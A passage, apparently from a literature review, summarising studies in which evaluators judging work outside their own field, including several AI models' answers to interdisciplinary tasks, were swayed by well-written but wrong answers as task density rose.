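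Fewer studies have looked at experts working outside their own subject. The clearest case is Eriksson's postgraduates in the humanities and social sciences, who were impressed by the equation. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators assess several models' answers to interdisciplinary tasks over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers. They also tended to confuse correctness with relevance and consistency. The team changed the scoring method along with the tasks, so density may not be the only reason.
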